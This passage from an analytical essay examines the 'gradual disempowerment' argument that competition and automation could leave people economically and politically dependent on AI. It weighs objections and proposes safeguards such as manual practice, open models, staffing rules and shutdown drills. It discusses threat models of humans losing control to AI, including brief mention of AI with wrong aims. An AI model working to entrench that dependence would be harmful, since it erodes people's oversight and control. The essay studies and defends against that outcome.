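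Recovery also works differently at the scale of a country, because people learn from each other. Suppose a country needs 10,000 people with some skill, and each expert can train two others a year, who can then teach too. The number of experts triples each year. Starting from 1,000 experts, it takes log(10)/log(3), or about two years, to reach 10,000. Starting from 100, it takes about four years, and from ten, a little over six. Real training is slower, especially in medicine, but the pattern would be similar. Each tenfold loss of experts adds about the same delay, as long as someone can still teach. If nobody can, people would have to rebuild the skill from records, or from the machines if those still worked.

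The deskilling studies support the modest claim that people can lose attention, or fail to learn, when a machine does the work. Concluding that a whole society couldn't take the work back also requires an argument about institutions.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of that argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They ask whether the economy, culture and the state could come to function without people. If so, people might lose the influence needed to take work back from machines, even if they still had the skill to do it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

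Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People can put deliberate pressure on them through votes, strikes and boycotts, but institutions also need people in order to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, so companies need people as customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

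The oil states offer some evidence, but Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, so the need for taxes can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of admittedly rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects instead that what matters is whether decisions are good for people, whoever makes them. Human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that really shared people's aims might govern better. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that each AI system might do exactly what its operator asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. For example, a tax office's software could faithfully follow the ministry's instructions even if the ministry no longer needed to please anyone.

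The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI might compete at nearly all cognitive work, including the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Wages would then disappear, and most people would lose their power as consumers.

The best reply is in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which argues that if machines do all the work, the income would go to their human owners. Even if AI systems could earn money for themselves, governments could tax that income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Gradual disempowerment* likewise couldn't see how the shareholders, the taxpayers and the corrupt politicians would all fail to get rich.

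This reply is convincing against the idea that every human would lose economic power, but much less so for people who own no shares. Even according to the notes, economic power would probably become very concentrated. Someone with no wage and no capital would depend on the owners, or on a government willing to tax them. This is much like Kaczynski's second case, in which ordinary people live at the mercy of a small elite that controls the machines. The objection therefore narrows Kulveit and colleagues' claim but does not refute the claim that most people could become dependent.

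Competition is supposed to drive the change. AI systems can work without rest, and a company can copy them, which it can't do with a trained employee. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps humans in its armed forces may fear a rival that has replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues add an effect they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop studying it, which makes the machine more necessary when it arrives. There is already some evidence for this effect, since executives have cut staff because of what they expected AI to do. The effect also means that forecasts of rapid progress can help produce dependence even when they are wrong.

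The notes argue that the competition may be weaker than it looks, because only a few governments and companies lead in AI. Their leaders would have strong reasons to avoid competing until they lost power, would deal with each other repeatedly, and could ask truthful AI advisers where their policies were leading. This seems right about the most extreme outcomes but is less reassuring about ordinary workplaces, where thousands of insurers, hospitals and software firms decide separately how many experts to keep. Insurers don't risk losing control of the world by letting their assessors go, so they lack the motive to coordinate that the notes attribute to those leaders. The notes also describe a case that is harder for their view, with about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI products, where agreement would be much more difficult.

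Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can run in either direction, so they may not keep each other in check. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to sway both the law and public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer relies on them for taxes.

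Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies also contain feedback that resists change, such as protest, political conflict and dislike, and he finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. When enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI might set off a social upheaval before the AI exists.

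Jedlička's complaint resembles the one Brown and Duguid made about Joy in 2001, and has the same strength and limit. He gives good reasons to expect interruptions and reversals, but he doesn't claim that they would be pleasant or that resistance would win. His argument is a reason to think a smooth decline less likely and the range of other outcomes wider. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance, and expect it to become harder as AI improves surveillance and takes over policing. Neither side offers a way to measure whether resistance or the forces working against it are stronger.

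The last step in the argument, that the loss can't be undone, has the least support. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, and they would have powerful AI to help them. If everyone were losing out, they would all have a reason to stop it. The notes include a guess that a scenario in which all humans lose power, even though AI does what its operators want, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. That figure is one person's impression, but the reasoning behind it is sensible.

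Kulveit and colleagues answer in part that the warning could come late. In their simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. A government watching wages would see good news for most of that time. Even people who notice a problem may be unable to act on it together. These points make a slow response plausible, but they don't establish that the outcome would be "effectively irreversible", as the abstract puts it, because that would require that no later generation, government or group of owners could change course.

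Premise 4 requires only that recovery be unbearable, even if it is possible in the end. Most countries would find a recovery that took 20 years and involved a deep recession unbearable. The argument gives a reason to expect recovery to become harder as institutions reorganise, and the objections give reasons to expect people to resist accepting that hardship. How hard recovery becomes depends a good deal on what people keep in reserve.

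### What would keep dependence reversible

Keeping people in practice is the obvious safeguard. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The insurance office could do the same by giving its assessors some claims to settle without AI. If AI makes the work s times as fast and staff do a share h of it by hand, the total time they need, compared with using AI for everything, is:

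(1 − h) + h·s

The office's AI system raised output from 100 claims a week to 160, so the speedup, s, is 1.6. If staff did a tenth of the claims by hand, the whole job would take 0.9 + 0.16, or 1.06 times as long as with AI alone. Many managers would accept 6% more time to keep their staff able to work without AI. But for the programmer who expected AI to cut 20 hours of work to two, s is 10, and doing a tenth of the work by hand would make the whole job take 1.9 times as long. With a speedup of 100, it would take almost 11 times as long.

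Staying in practice therefore costs a firm more as machines improve. This is one of the few direct links between the pace of AI progress and premise 4, since a firm that could easily afford unaided practice in 2026 might find it ruinous a few years later, especially if its rivals skipped it. The firm could have its staff do less of their work by hand, and a small amount of well-chosen practice might be enough to maintain their skills. The amount needed varies between skills, and no one has measured it for most office work.

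The kind of practice may also matter. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, far more than any firm is likely to arrange, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the cause was inattention, more unaided practice might not have helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying techniques that force people to think before they see the machine's answer. For instance, a doctor might record a finding before turning on the software. The experiment in Turkey is consistent with this, because the chatbot that withheld answers did little or no harm to learning.

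Rival suppliers and open models protect users against losing access to one company's AI. An open model is one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, so users can run their own copy. The developer can't switch that copy off, raise its price or withdraw it after a dispute. Users still need computers, electricity and someone who knows how to run the model. Open models are probably the cheapest protection for a government worried about foreign suppliers, but like backup suppliers, they leave people just as dependent on AI in general.

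A manual fallback can help if every model fails, at least for a while. It works best where the need is small or can wait. A hospital with paper forms and a list of urgent patients can get through a day without its computers, but it can't keep a screening programme going on paper if the programme needs AI to read the scans. Where AI has increased needs, a realistic plan has to specify in advance which ones will go unmet. Planners also have to rehearse the plan, because written procedures go out of date when the people who wrote them leave.

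The law can make firms keep paying for staff who can work without AI, even when competition would otherwise push them to stop. If every insurer has to keep a certain number of trained assessors, none loses customers to rivals that cut theirs. Banks already have to hold capital against losses on the same principle. Rules that only require a human signature are weaker, since people may soon sign without checking. Firms would find it harder to comply only on paper if they had to test whether staff can work unaided.

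Regulators would need to know where dependence is growing. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how much work and decision-making has passed to AI, but not how long recovery would take if it became unavailable. The most direct way to learn that is to turn the system off for a planned week and count what doesn't get done. Such a test causes little disruption while people can still do most of the work. As they lose that ability, it becomes more disruptive and more alarming to propose.
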